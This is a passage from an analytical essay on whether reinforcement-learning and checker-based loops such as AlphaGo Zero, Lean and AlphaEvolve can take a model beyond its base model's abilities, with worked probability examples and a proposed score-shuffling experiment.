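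That conclusion is stronger than the measure can support, because what counts as within the base model's reach depends on *k*. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large *k*, even random words would contain a correct answer, but they reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts. That is a fair reply for the models they tested, but it does not show that the base model limits reinforcement learning in general. AlphaGo Zero's first network, for example, played at random, so it could in principle have played a perfect game. If good play takes 100 particular moves, each from about 250 legal ones, the chance of that is about 1 in 10²⁴⁰. If training that network still counts as only "sharpening" what was already possible, then "sharpening" does not imply a limit on what training can achieve.

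The training in these experiments may have stayed close to the base model because a model learns only from problems it sometimes solves. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training draws 16 answers, the chance that at least one is correct is 0.16%. If practice on easier problems first raises the success rate to 1 in 100, the chance becomes 15%. Training that moves from easier problems to harder ones is called a curriculum, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. The new mathematical results can't settle the dispute, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the base model behind them would have found the same proofs.

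### Is a checker outside input?

A defender of the original argument can answer that none of these loops was closed. If somebody has to supply a checker, the new results came partly from outside the loop, and the conclusion about closed loops still holds.

That answer is correct by the definition used here, but it supports only the conclusion. It doesn't support the premise that a model can generate only from what it learned, because the model wrote the new idea before the checker accepted it. In the selection example, the checker contributes only the roughly 13 bits needed to pick one sample out of 10,000, while the idea itself may run to many pages.

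How much a loop takes from outside also depends on its checker. The rules of Go and the program Lean are fixed, contain no facts about the world beyond the game or the axioms, and need no attention once the loop is running. For this reason, Schaul places Lean inside his closed system. A group of models could even apply the rules themselves, though slowly and with mistakes.

The defender has a better case with AlphaEvolve, where people write an evaluator for each problem and often rewrite it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who added a good deal of human knowledge to the loop by spending many months discovering which constraints and scores would guide the system towards valid solutions. Laboratory experiments would add still more knowledge, because their results do not follow from anything the model already has.

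### Without a task

A loop with a checker can succeed even if the model strongly tends to produce similar answers. If 9,999 samples out of 10,000 were the same stock idea, the system could discard them and keep the exception. AlphaEvolve also builds each new prompt from programs that have scored well, so a repetitive answer with a low score soon stops appearing in the prompts. In a conversation, every message goes into the context, good or bad, and makes similar messages more likely.

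These results are therefore not evidence against the drift that both Anthropic and Kong and colleagues observed in models without a task. A task does not always prevent drift, however. Chen and colleagues gave groups a topic for research proposals but no checker, and their separate discussions still ended with similar ideas.

An experimenter could measure what the checker contributes by running AlphaEvolve twice on the same problem, once normally and once with the scores shuffled among the programs. Both runs would use the same model, prompts and amount of computation, but programs in the shuffled run would survive at random. As in the word-frequency loop, lines of programs would die out, and the stored programs would probably become more alike without getting better.
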